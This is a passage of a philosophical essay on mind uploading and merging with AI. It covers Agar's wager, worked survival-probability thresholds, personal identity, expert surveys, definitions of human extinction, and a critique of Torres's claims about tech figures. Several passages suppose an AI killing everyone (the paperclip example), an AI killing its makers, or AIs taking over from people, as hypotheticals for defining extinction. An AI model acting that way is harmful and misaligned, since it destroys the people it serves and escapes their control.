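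Agar also doubts that a far greater intellect would be worth far more to the person choosing it. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Someone who already expects a very long and healthy life, and can learn languages easily, may have few desires that only uploading would satisfy. Uploading might even destroy some of the desires they have. Agar says parents would find it as chilling to stop caring about their children as to become unable to protect them.

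Agar applies the wager to gradual replacement as well as scan-and-copy uploading. In gradual replacement, it applies at the step where electronic circuits take over from the brain as the main carrier of someone's mind. He expects people to accept artificial parts for peripheral jobs such as processing vision, so on his view a customer might buy the early stages of Merge but should stop well before the end.

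### Levy's objections and Agar's reply

Agar had written that the wager needs only a probability above zero that Searle is right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that a rule against anything that might kill you forbids too much to guide action. It would rule out crossing the road, and also the partial brain implants that Agar recommends, since replacing even one region might end consciousness. Pascal could ignore the exact odds because his reward was infinite, but no outcome in Agar's table has infinite value.

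Levy also accused Agar of counting what future people would lose by dying while measuring what they would gain by present-day tastes. According to a summary of the debate published by the think tank IEET, Levy compared a certain £1 million with a 1% chance of £150 million. Most people would take the certain million, but a multimillionaire might not. Similarly, people who have been healthy for three centuries might find ordinary enhancements dull and long for what only an upload can have.

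In his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), Agar accepted that the odds matter. He argued that the risk is still high enough to make uploading irrational, because people should take seriously the chance that they are wrong when equally informed and apparently unbiased opponents disagree. Suppose an all-knowing being offers a small cash prize if your philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. In *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), John Danaher objects that this restates the wager in a more general form and gives no new reason to accept it. The example also assumes that the prize is small, while Levy disputes that the benefit of uploading would be.

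A different objection appears in a LessWrong thread on Agar's paper, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. A commenter argued that if one side may assume a risk that uploading undetectably destroys the mind, the other may assume that minds undetectably destroy themselves unless people upload. But the first risk is more credible, because Searle and the defenders of integrated information theory have given arguments for it and nobody has argued for the second. Modesty towards serious opponents justifies giving the first risk a probability well above zero. Whether that makes uploading irrational depends on what the person uploading would give up.

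### How sure would a customer have to be?

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that merging gives 1,000 good years with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise, and that every year is worth the same. On average, merging then yields 1,000 × *p* years. Someone who expects *B* years without merging should accept if:

*p* > *B* / 1,000

The last column of the table assumes instead that the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, so 1,000 years are worth five times as much as 40 years, rather than 25 times. This is one way to express Agar's point about the lottery.

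| Customer's prospects without merging | Merge if *p* exceeds | Merge if *p* exceeds (extra years count for less) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.008%, or 1 in 12,000 | 0.9% |
| 40 years | 4% | 20% |
| 800 years, thanks to biological medicine | 80% | 89% |

Eight hundred years is a plausible lifespan for a person who has stopped ageing. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen start from the 2019 death rate for Americans aged 30 to 31, which was 0.13%. If that yearly risk never rose, people would live for about 770 years on average before an accident or illness killed them.

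Agar says that a customer who is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right should still refuse. In this example, that customer would break even if they had 800 years to lose, and valuing later years any less would make refusing the better choice. If they had only 40 years to lose, they would be giving up 40 years for an average of 800. The wager therefore depends mainly on the assumption that biological life extension will be available, and much less on Searle's argument. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer if it arrived first.

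He also says his argument requires only that life extension is likely to arrive sooner than uploading. Danaher finds this puzzling, because by the time anyone faces the choice, life extension will either exist or not. The person choosing needs to know the chance of getting it in time. If someone with 40 years left has a 10% chance of an 800-year life, staying biological gives them 116 years on average, and the threshold is 11.6%. If the chance is 50%, the threshold rises to 42%.

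The 1,000-year figure is just as important. If an upload lasted 100,000 years and every year counted equally, even someone with 800 years to lose should accept any chance of survival above 0.8%. Agar answers that the extra years and powers would mean little to the person choosing, but Levy thinks this relies on the wrong person's tastes. Agar replied that the values of a vastly expanded mind might be alien to anyone choosing now, and that such a mind might lose its individuality in something like a hive.

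The thresholds also assume a single chance to merge. Usually a healthy person would do better to wait, live out most of the 40 years, and merge near the end. Waiting is risky because an accident might kill them first or dementia might destroy the memories they want to save. If the chance of missing the opportunity is one in ten, merging today gains an average of 100 × *p* years over merging later but puts the 40 biological years at risk, so it makes sense only if *p* is above 40%. Someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease has much more reason to merge soon.

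The customer has to combine several doubts to estimate *p*. Agar's table omits one of them, that the upload could be conscious but somebody else. A customer might be 80% confident that the upload would be conscious, 50% confident that a conscious upload would be them, and 90% confident that the clinic would make no mistakes. Multiplying these gives 36%, which is enough for someone with 40 years left and a single chance, but far too little for someone with 800. Danaher warns that almost anything looks improbable if you multiply enough uncertain claims, so the customer should avoid counting the same doubt twice.

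### If the copy's life has value

The calculation so far gives no value to an upload that is conscious but isn't the customer, though many people would give it some. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, compares this with caring about what happens to one's children, adopted children or books after one's death. Suppose a customer has 40 years left and the upload would last 1,000 years. The customer thinks there is a 1% chance of surviving and a 50% chance that the upload will be a conscious successor, and values each year of the successor's life at a tenth of a year of their own. Merging is then worth 10 years for the chance of survival and 50 for the successor, a total of 60, compared with 40 for not merging.

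Parfit thought that what matters is a chain of psychological connections, not identity. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that on this view, the whole life of a slowly changing upload can count. If only direct connections such as memories matter, the upload's later centuries count for little once it has forgotten the person who entered the clinic. The same is true of the later centuries of an 800-year biological life. If only the first hundred years counted in either case, the threshold chance of survival would be 40% for the person with 40 years left. The person with 800 years left would have no reason to take any risk, because staying biological would already give them every year that counts.

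Mandik also gives a more surprising argument for taking the risk, which is that the belief that we survive through digital backups would spread whether or not it is true. In the example, Mary holds this belief, so she makes many backups, which behave as if they shared her belief and make more. Bob thinks a backup would be someone else, so he makes none and dies. People who think a rough copy is good enough would do even better than Mary, because rough copies need less storage. Mandik cites estimates that range from 10^45 bits for a whole body down to one terabyte for a record of someone's mannerisms, memories and attitudes.

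This explains why a society might fill up with uploads who say they survived, but it gives Bob no reason to believe them. The belief that spreads fastest would be the one that requires the least resemblance between a person and their copy, and it would spread just as fast if every upload were a zombie. Mandik leaves as a separate question whether a belief's success at spreading is a rational basis for holding it.

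He takes inspiration from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which biological humans refuse to upload shortly before a burst of radiation kills all life on Earth. Like terminally ill patients, they were about to die anyway, so even a small chance of survival would have been a good reason to accept.

### If the upload's life could be terrible

Almost any *p* is enough for a patient with a month to live only because the worst outcome in the example is death. But an upload might wake up to a life worse than death. Whoever ran the computer could control everything the upload experienced and prevent it from ending its life. The harm could also be unintended. Turner and Schneider mention that if suffering comes from thinking, as some Buddhists believe, making people think faster could make them suffer more.

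Let *b* be the probability that merging leads to 1,000 bad years, each as bad as a good year is good. Merging is now worth 1,000 × (*p* − *b*) years. The person with 40 years left needs *p* to exceed *b* by four percentage points. The dying patient needs *p* to exceed *b* only very slightly, but a patient who expected a 5% chance of a good life and a 6% chance of a terrible one should still refuse. Anyone who offers uploads to the dying would therefore have to show both that the technology works and that an upload could leave a terrible life.

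### Metaphysical humility

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" because they think there is too much disagreement about personal identity for anyone to trust a promise that their mind will transfer to a new substrate. They advise against giving up parts of your biological brain if you suspect that you are your brain, and favour biological therapies that keep it alive for longer. They also want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. Customers might see a counsellor first, as many American medical centres require before genetic tests.

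A counsellor couldn't tell a customer what *p* is, but could ask what other treatments they had tried and how long they expected to live. Humility alone isn't a reason to refuse, because someone who is unsure whether a procedure is fatal is also unsure whether it would save them. It is a reason for caution when people have a lot to lose and good alternatives, which is the situation Turner and Schneider mostly have in mind.

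Schneider's own preferences fit this. She told Horgan that she would stick to "slow, biological enhancements", which would neither damage her brain nor change her abilities too quickly. But if she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might make a leap of faith and accept some brain chips. Even then, she is convinced that uploading would only create a doppelganger, which is a good reason to choose the chips if both are available. If uploading were the only option, however, refusing it on that ground would require more than 99.99% confidence that she is right on the equal-years figures above, and about 99% on the more cautious ones. Such confidence is hard to reconcile with the humility she recommends. Fear of a terrible existence would be a better reason to refuse.

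### What philosophers, neuroscientists and the public think

A customer might hope to take *p* from the experts. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey of philosophers. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered the question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, and 27.5% towards the view that it is survival.

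The survey also covered Searle's best-known argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and produces perfect Chinese replies. Among philosophers of all kinds, 67% said the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said it does, although Agar had suspected that philosophers of mind would be rather hostile to the argument. Yet 39% thought some future AI systems would be conscious, while 27% rejected this, so many who agree with Searle about the room evidently don't extend his conclusion to all machines.

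The 27.5% is the share of philosophers who leaned towards survival, not the probability of surviving. The survey counts a philosopher who is 51% sure that uploading is death the same as one who is 99% sure. If every philosopher were 55% sure, all of them would lean towards death, although each would put the chance of survival at 45%. The question also didn't distinguish gradual replacement from scanning and copying, which matters a lot on some theories. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that the results are a guide to the truth, because they aren't sure that philosophy tends to converge on it.

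Neuroscientists can help with a different part of *p*. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, though they disagreed about which physical details matter. Unlike the philosophers, these participants gave probabilities. The median participant gave around a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to create a successful emulation, and expected the first human emulation around 2125. But they were judging whether an emulation could work, and neuroscience doesn't settle whether a working emulation would be the person whose brain it copied.

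In experiments published in 2010, Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno found that the framing of a case affected whether members of the public thought someone could survive losing their psychological characteristics. Sara Weaver and John Turri reported in 2018 that people consistently judged one person to exist in two places at once, which most philosophers consider impossible.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who lets tiny robots replace his neurons one at a time. His body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral approval of his decision averaged 4.58 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers. In the story, he wakes up, so these figures measure approval of uploading that works, not whether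 people think it would work. Earlier studies had found more approval among people who feared death and among those familiar with science fiction, but neither trait is evidence that anyone would survive uploading.

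## What would have to continue for humanity to survive?

If everyone on Earth bought Merge, every customer might survive even though the human species no longer existed. Or they might all die and leave behind successors who spoke their languages and finished writing their novels. It isn't obvious whether humanity would have survived in either case.

On the view Finneron-Burns takes in *‘Humanity’*, more than human bodies would have to continue for humanity to survive. She tests the usual definition of humanity, all living human beings, against three cases in which *Homo sapiens* lives on, and she thinks humanity is over in each. In the first, a catastrophe leaves a single man and woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. She also discusses an example from the philosopher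 Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks the species would survive this, but that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost.

Ambiguity about what counts as human can hide serious disagreements. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that two people can both oppose human extinction but want opposite things. One wants *Homo sapiens* to last, while the other would welcome its replacement by a superior species, which they would call human.

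### Extinction with and without successors

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction in the book *Human Extinction*. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, explains the three that matter most here:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
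- Normative extinction: humans have successors, but the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

An asteroid that killed everyone would cause both terminal and final extinction. If genetically modified posthumans with brain implants outlived the last ordinary humans, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres also considers an AI that kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. This wouldn't be final extinction either, because the AI would be a successor, but most people would call it normative extinction.

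A completed merger always leaves someone or something behind, so it couldn't cause final extinction unless the successors later died out too. It could cause terminal extinction. Whether it also caused normative extinction would depend on what successors ought to have.

### Five candidates

The simplest answer is that the biological species must continue. Finneron-Burns thinks this is necessary but not enough, and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She explains why bodies matter using the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to humans. Whether humans or robots write symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it can still matter to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind.

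Agar says in *Humanity's End* that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another (quoted in Danaher, 2011, *The Species-Relativist Argument*). He calls this species-relativism. For example, a being that never ages or eats might see no value in a family dinner, and humans might see none in how that being lives.

Other writers require only an unbroken line of descent, whatever the descendants are made of. Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Bostrom defines humanity even more broadly, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Taken literally, this would include intelligent raccoons that evolved after humans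 had died out. But Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes another paper in which Bostrom says that such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future, so he seems to have descent in mind too.

A person who wants to merge with AI to stay alive may care most about the survival of people who exist now. According to Torres's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. Defining humanity as the people alive today is odd, because they could all die of old age without humanity ending. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the old ones. Uploading makes this definition more important, because individuals might for the first time outlive their species.

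Some philosophers do think that only existing people matter when humanity ends. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. On these views, if everyone freely decided not to have children, the species would disappear and nothing bad would have happened. Torres broadly accepts this. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". One reason is the number of people who would never live. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, or about 60,000 for every person alive today.

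A fourth candidate is the inheritance of human values and culture. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. He adds that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them (quoted by Convergence Analysis). His definition therefore combines descent from humans with an inherited ability to work out what is right and act on it.

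Kurzweil gives a different answer. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he told Fortune in November 2026. He added that the language and purpose now inside machines came from people and "did not come from Mars". If he is right, merging would be a very human thing to do and could hardly end humanity. But his definition fits some cases badly. An AI that kept improving itself after killing its makers would easily qualify as human, while a shepherd content to think as his grandparents did barely would. A society that banned further enhancement might also have ended humanity without harming anyone.

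### A society with nobody in it

The remaining candidate is consciousness. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how a society of uploads might lose it without any disaster. At first, people upload and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts can rent an arithmetic module, and one that finds decisions tiresome can hire an executive module to manage its life. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so they earn more. Uploads that keep all their own faculties instead of renting modules gradually lose out to more efficient competitors.

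Bostrom doubts that the resulting networks would have to be conscious. A corporation can be cleverer than its employees, but we don't usually think it has feelings of its own. Economic growth and scientific discovery might continue with "nobody there to benefit from it". In *Superintelligence* he called this a Disneyland with no children. He thinks replacing neurons with silicon makes no fundamental moral difference, so the loss wouldn't come from that change.

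The story depends on human minds being an inefficient way to organise intelligence. Bostrom admits that the best arithmetic module might work only with a language module made to fit it. If so, something like a whole human mind could remain competitive, but he sees no good reason to be confident of this.

Consciousness is a poor definition of humanity, since bats are probably conscious and would not carry humanity on. It makes more sense as a condition that any successor has to meet, and there may be others. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the workers of the future are conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days. Unless something limited the copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, and few could afford to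 make jokes or music for their own sake.

### Six kinds of merger, if everyone chose them

The table shows whether each of these things would continue if everyone on Earth adopted the same form of merger.

| Form of merger | Species | Line of descent | People alive now | Values and culture | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on an assistant or chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes |
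| BCI that only reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested if it connects to a chatbot | Yes |
| Bidirectional BCI | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it rewrites memory on a large scale | Contested | Yes |
| Implant that replaces a brain function | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the replacement is small | Yes | Depends on the function |
| Gradual replacement | Contested | Yes, if the successors have moral status | Contested | Yes, at first | Contested |
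| Scan-and-copy uploading, brain destroyed | No | Yes, if the uploads have moral status | Contested | Yes, at first | Contested |

The mildest form is marked as contested because people could lose abilities without losing any brain tissue. In one version of Finneron-Burns's virus case, humans come to depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. By her definition, chatbots could then end humanity even if everyone were physically healthy. Torres, who has a similar worry, asked a class of 350 students at the end of 2025 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of lost intelligence, because many of those students could have been thinking of the same few classmates, and someone who has a chatbot write an essay can still reason.

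A bidirectional implant puts values at risk in another way, because a device that stimulates the brain might change what its owner wants. If a company could use it to make every user love its products, the users would still be human beings with a culture, but much of that culture would no longer be their own.

Gradual replacement need not end the species. If surgeons replaced only the brain, the patient would still have a living human body, with human DNA and working ovaries or testicles. Two such patients could conceive a child in the usual way, and the child would be born with an ordinary brain. The species would end only if people also gave up their bodies, or if everyone stopped having children.

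Scan-and-copy uploading that spares the brain isn't in the table, because the copies would exist alongside the original people, and everything in the top row would continue for as long as those people and their descendants did.

### If everyone uploads

Suppose everyone alive is uploaded by Moravec's gradual operation and nobody keeps a living body. Nobody is forced into it, and the uploads talk and act just as the patients did.

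The species became extinct when the last human body died, which in Torres's terms is terminal extinction. Finneron-Burns considers a similar case, in which the uploads live longer than humans, feel no physical pain and have more time for "robot games and leisure". She still concludes that humanity has ended.

Uploads continue the line of descent, and the connection is unusually close because each upload comes from one particular person. Ord's definition would also include them, as long as they still responded to moral reasons.

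Whether the people survived depends on which theory of personal identity is correct. If a person is a chain of memories and character, nobody died, but if a person is a brain, about eight billion people died, most of them believing that they would wake up. This is the main question for someone who holds an equivalence view, because the operation could have been either harmless or the worst catastrophe in history. The patients' consent doesn't make the second possibility much better because, unlike people who decide not to have children, they would have lost decades of their own lives that they meant to live.

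Uploads would at first keep their values and culture, including their jokes and quarrels. Agar's argument gives a reason to doubt that this would last, since much of human culture is about bodies, food, birth and death. After a thousand years, an upload might no longer understand why people wrote love poems, even if it still knew every one.

Consciousness would survive uploading if functionalists are right, but perhaps not if experience requires living tissue. Torres says that most people who look forward to digital successors would call a world of zombies (beings without conscious experience) worthless, no matter how much it resembled ours. If the uploads are zombies, uploading would also be a case of normative extinction.

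Someone who accepts both functionalism and a psychological theory of identity would therefore conclude that only the species had ended. Someone who thinks that people are brains and that only living things are conscious would conclude that the line of descent and the outward culture had continued, but with nobody left to enjoy them. The two would disagree about what happened to each patient even if they defined humanity the same way.

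### Can people make a machine their child by calling it one?

Moravec and Altman have suggested that AIs are humanity's descendants. If so, AIs taking over may seem no worse than one generation giving way to the next, as happens every thirty years or so. Torres rejects this conclusion and thinks Altman's comparisons between people and language models encourage it.

Descent from humans is far too weak a test of whether humanity survives. The paperclip AI comes from human engineers and might learn its language from human books. It is part of humanity on Bostrom's literal definition, so if it killed everyone, that would not be human extinction. Bostrom would still object, because he counts the permanent and drastic loss of a desirable future as an existential catastrophe even if intelligent life continues. But that objection depends on what makes a future desirable, not on descent.

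Greaves and MacAskill's definition excludes the paperclip AI if it lacks moral status, and Ord's excludes it if it can't respond to moral reasons. Their definitions are more plausible because they don't depend on what the builders say. A company calling its model a child is not evidence that the model is conscious or decent.

The survival of humanity, however we define it, is not enough to make a replacement acceptable, because even a worthy descendant could come to power in an unacceptable way. Parents don't usually mind that their children will outlive them, but they would mind if their children killed them for the house. Torres notes that if an AI with full moral status murdered everyone, humanity would persist on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, and the event would be more like genocide than extinction.

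Descent is useful as one condition among several. Aliens who were conscious, kind and fond of Bach would not be a continuation of humanity, even if they preserved his music. Uploads have a much better claim than the aliens, and a better one than an AI trained on billions of people's writing, which does not descend from any particular person.

### What if everyone welcomes the change?

The species criterion has the opposite problem, because it counts some harmless changes as the end of humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into another species of *Homo*, and that most existential risk researchers would presumably see nothing especially bad in that. Bostrom says that people could change themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, and that this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". He is sympathetic to such changes, as the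 title of his *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) shows.

To condemn such changes, a defender of the species needs a reason why its boundary matters. Danaher reconstructs Agar's reason roughly like this:

1. Humans should promote or honour their values, and should avoid policies that might fail to do so.
2. Experiences that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
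3. Radical enhancement may create beings outside the human species.
4. It may therefore create beings whose lives have no value from a human point of view.

Conclusion: humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

Agar's conclusion is compatible with many enhancements. In his later book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he accepts some moderate enhancements, which raise abilities to levels within or close to what humans can currently achieve, but rejects radical ones, which go far beyond that.

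Danaher doubts that the boundary between species matters so much morally. If posthuman lives are worthless only from a human point of view, people might ask why they shouldn't adopt a different one. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures, although different species may share some experiences, such as pain. The first premise is also very demanding. It relies on a precautionary principle, and Danaher says Agar must specify how bad an outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should then do. Without those limits, the principle would forbid almost anything, including having children, since they may grow up to reject everything their parents value.

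Agar has a better reply to the claim that every customer will be glad they merged. McBain (2014), reviewing the later book, explains Agar's idea of a transformative change, which alters a person so much that it causes and justifies a significant change in how they evaluate a wide range of their own experiences. If merging does this, customers' later satisfaction is poor evidence that they chose well, because merging also changed the standards they judge by. But growing up does something similar, and few adults wish they had remained six years old. Agar's reply shows that customers' satisfaction can't settle whether people should merge, but it doesn't show that they should refuse.

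Individual consent also leaves out the combined effect of everyone's choices. Parents who raise their children in a more widely spoken language usually have good reasons, and each child may benefit. But if all the parents in a valley do this, the old language dies, although nobody chose that. We can regret the loss without thinking that any family did wrong. The end of *Homo sapiens* through millions of welcome upgrades could be a similar loss. It would give people a reason to keep some unmodified humans, but not to forbid anyone's upgrade.

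Finneron-Burns would probably want more protection than this, because she thinks humanity survives only if the species continues. But her appeal to kinship makes it hard to exclude people who used to be members of the species. If a woman uploaded her mind by gradual replacement and then called her daughter, the daughter might wonder whether the caller was really her mother, or was even conscious. If she were convinced of both, she probably wouldn't feel that her mother had become a different kind of being.

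## Is merger a replacement of humanity under another name?

Émile Torres thinks that people who promise to save humanity by merging it with AI are describing its extinction. In *The Nation* in July 2026, Torres distinguished technologies that "enhance humanity as humanity", such as pacemakers, cochlear implants and the stone tools that *Homo habilis* used to scrape meat from bones, from those that would turn people into something else. Torres puts merging with AI in the second group. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age, and could pass memories and personality traits to one another as easily as people now send files. Individuals would blur into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". Torres considers such beings a new species and calls them digital posthumans.

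On this view, people who stayed biological wouldn't last long. Once machines and a merged elite could do all the useful work, nobody with power would have a reason to keep ordinary humans. Humanity would disappear even if the merge went exactly as planned, just as it would if AI killed everyone. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres compares Altman to a surgeon who admits that an operation will hurt but recommends it as "the only way to ensure that you die young".

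Torres calls the belief behind these plans "digital eschatology", eschatology being a set of beliefs about the end of the world as we know it. Its adherents think that digital beings will and should dominate the future. Not everyone Torres cites holds both beliefs. Musk expects biological intelligence to make up less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth, but he has sounded more resigned than pleased about it. The AI researcher Richard Sutton holds both. Torres's earlier Truthdig article, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

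### Does everyday reliance prepare people for replacement?

Torres agrees with Altman that the merge has already begun. Students who hand their thinking over to chatbots are making AI part of their minds, and might experience its loss as "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". Torres also thinks that each new use of AI, from term papers to pop songs, makes people more willing to accept a world run by machines.

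Some of the figures in *The Nation* are weaker than they look. Torres writes that more than half of teenagers use AI to complete their schoolwork. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used chatbots to "get help with schoolwork", which could mean asking for an explanation of an equation. Pew didn't ask whether they had used chatbots to write essays, as The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out. A photo caption in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, by Angelo (2026), also uses the word "complete". Torres has better support from another answer in the survey, in which nearly 60% of the teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often", though they mostly hadn't seen those students' homework.

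Torres also cites the non-profit Common Sense Media as finding that 72% of American teenagers use AI for companionship. In that 2025 survey, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, about half used one regularly, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. In Pew's survey, only 12% of teenagers had asked a chatbot for advice or emotional support.

Torres cites a Harvard Business School study for the claim that therapy and companionship are the most common use of chatbots. The claim seems to come from a 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* by Marc Zao-Sanders, who ranked uses based on online posts. People are probably more likely to post about being comforted by a chatbot than about getting help with a spreadsheet. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and several universities classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that only about 2% concerned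 relationships or personal reflection.

Even perfect figures would show only that people rely on chatbots. Torres gives no evidence that this reliance makes anyone more ready to be replaced, and opinion polls suggest the opposite. In Pew's surveys of American adults, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, as chatbots became part of ordinary life. People can dislike a technology and still depend on it, as many do with social media. But a student who depends on a chatbot can learn to write again, which is why Torres has to call the damage reversible.

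Torres is also inconsistent about whether these people have merged with AI. *The Nation* article treats chatbot friendships as an early form of the merge, but in the Truthdig article about Altman, Torres says that people in intimate relationships with AI haven't merged with the machines. The second description is more accurate, and it makes the step from chatbots to digital posthumans look much larger.

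### Page, Thiel and Yudkowsky on successors

Torres's case also depends on what powerful people in technology have said about the future of the species. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly sees digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and thinks things will almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. A journal article by Torres attributes the quoted phrase to *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark was summarising an argument he had heard Page have with Musk at a party, so the wording is Tegmark's rather than a transcript of Page's. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism" for treating silicon-based life as inferior, though *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* doesn't name Musk.

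*The Nation* adds a line about many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until "the best would win". This too is a paraphrase, by *New York Times* reporters who in 2023 reconstructed the two men's quarrel. The accounts agree closely enough that Page probably did hold roughly these views. They show that he was relaxed about digital minds overtaking humans, which is alarming in someone who controlled so much AI research, but they don't show that he wanted anyone dead.

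The evidence about the investor Peter Thiel is better documented but supports a weaker conclusion. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces the exchange, in which Thiel hesitated, said that many other questions were implicit in this one, and answered "Yes" when Douthat asked again. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) also reports the hesitation and the answer. Douthat had just been talking about successor species and mergers of mind and machine, so Thiel may have been unsure whether "the human race" included people who had changed themselves.

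Thiel's next remarks are more revealing than his pause. He wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, which would worry anyone who thinks humanity depends on keeping human nature roughly as it is. But he rejected uploading, saying "I'd rather have my body." Torres acknowledges this and treats him as a believer in a biological kind of transhumanism. Thiel is therefore a poor example of someone who wants a digital future.

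Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but according to *The Nation*, he would willingly sacrifice "all of humanity" to create superintelligent beings if this were the only reliable way to do it. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes his conversation with Daniel Faggella, who hopes humanity will build an AI he calls a "worthy successor". Yudkowsky said he would ultimately accept the trade for superintelligences "who still care about each other" and enjoy being alive, but insisted that people don't face this choice.

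Yudkowsky was answering a thought experiment. His answer shows that, if forced to choose, he would put a good future for some kind of mind above the survival of humans, and Torres is right that many of Yudkowsky's readers wouldn't expect this. But he wasn't proposing a plan. He campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and the title of his interview with Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, suggests a different route. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that modestly smarter humans would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. Making humans smarter in this way would seem to enhance "humanity as humanity", which Torres accepts.

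Yudkowsky's remark about clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park is harder to interpret. In the longer quotation, he wonders aloud whether humans in their present form should still be around, but he doesn't say where they would go or whether they would have agreed. Moments earlier, he said he could see the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth and refuse brain upgrades, so he doesn't seem to want to kill everyone who won't upgrade.

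However, he didn't extend the same freedom to parents. He questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children if "transhuman children" were possible, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. This gives Torres stronger evidence than the remark about the park, because if nobody had ordinary children, *Homo sapiens* would be gone in about a century, even if everyone alive could refuse to change.

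### The difference between merging and making successors

The clearest calls for replacement mostly come from people who aren't proposing a merger. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that artificial creatures might one day live better lives than humans on the same resources, and that people should then "engineer our extinction" to make room for them. No human would become one of these creatures. Sutton and Faggella also envision AIs taking over from people. If one of these plans succeeded, people alive today would be dead or, at best, no longer in charge.

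Moravec is the main exception, and Torres's description fits him almost perfectly. In a 1989 paper quoted in *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he wrote that he cheerfully concluded humanity was in "its last century" and was offering suggestions for speeding up its exit. He also designed several ways for individuals to merge with their successors.

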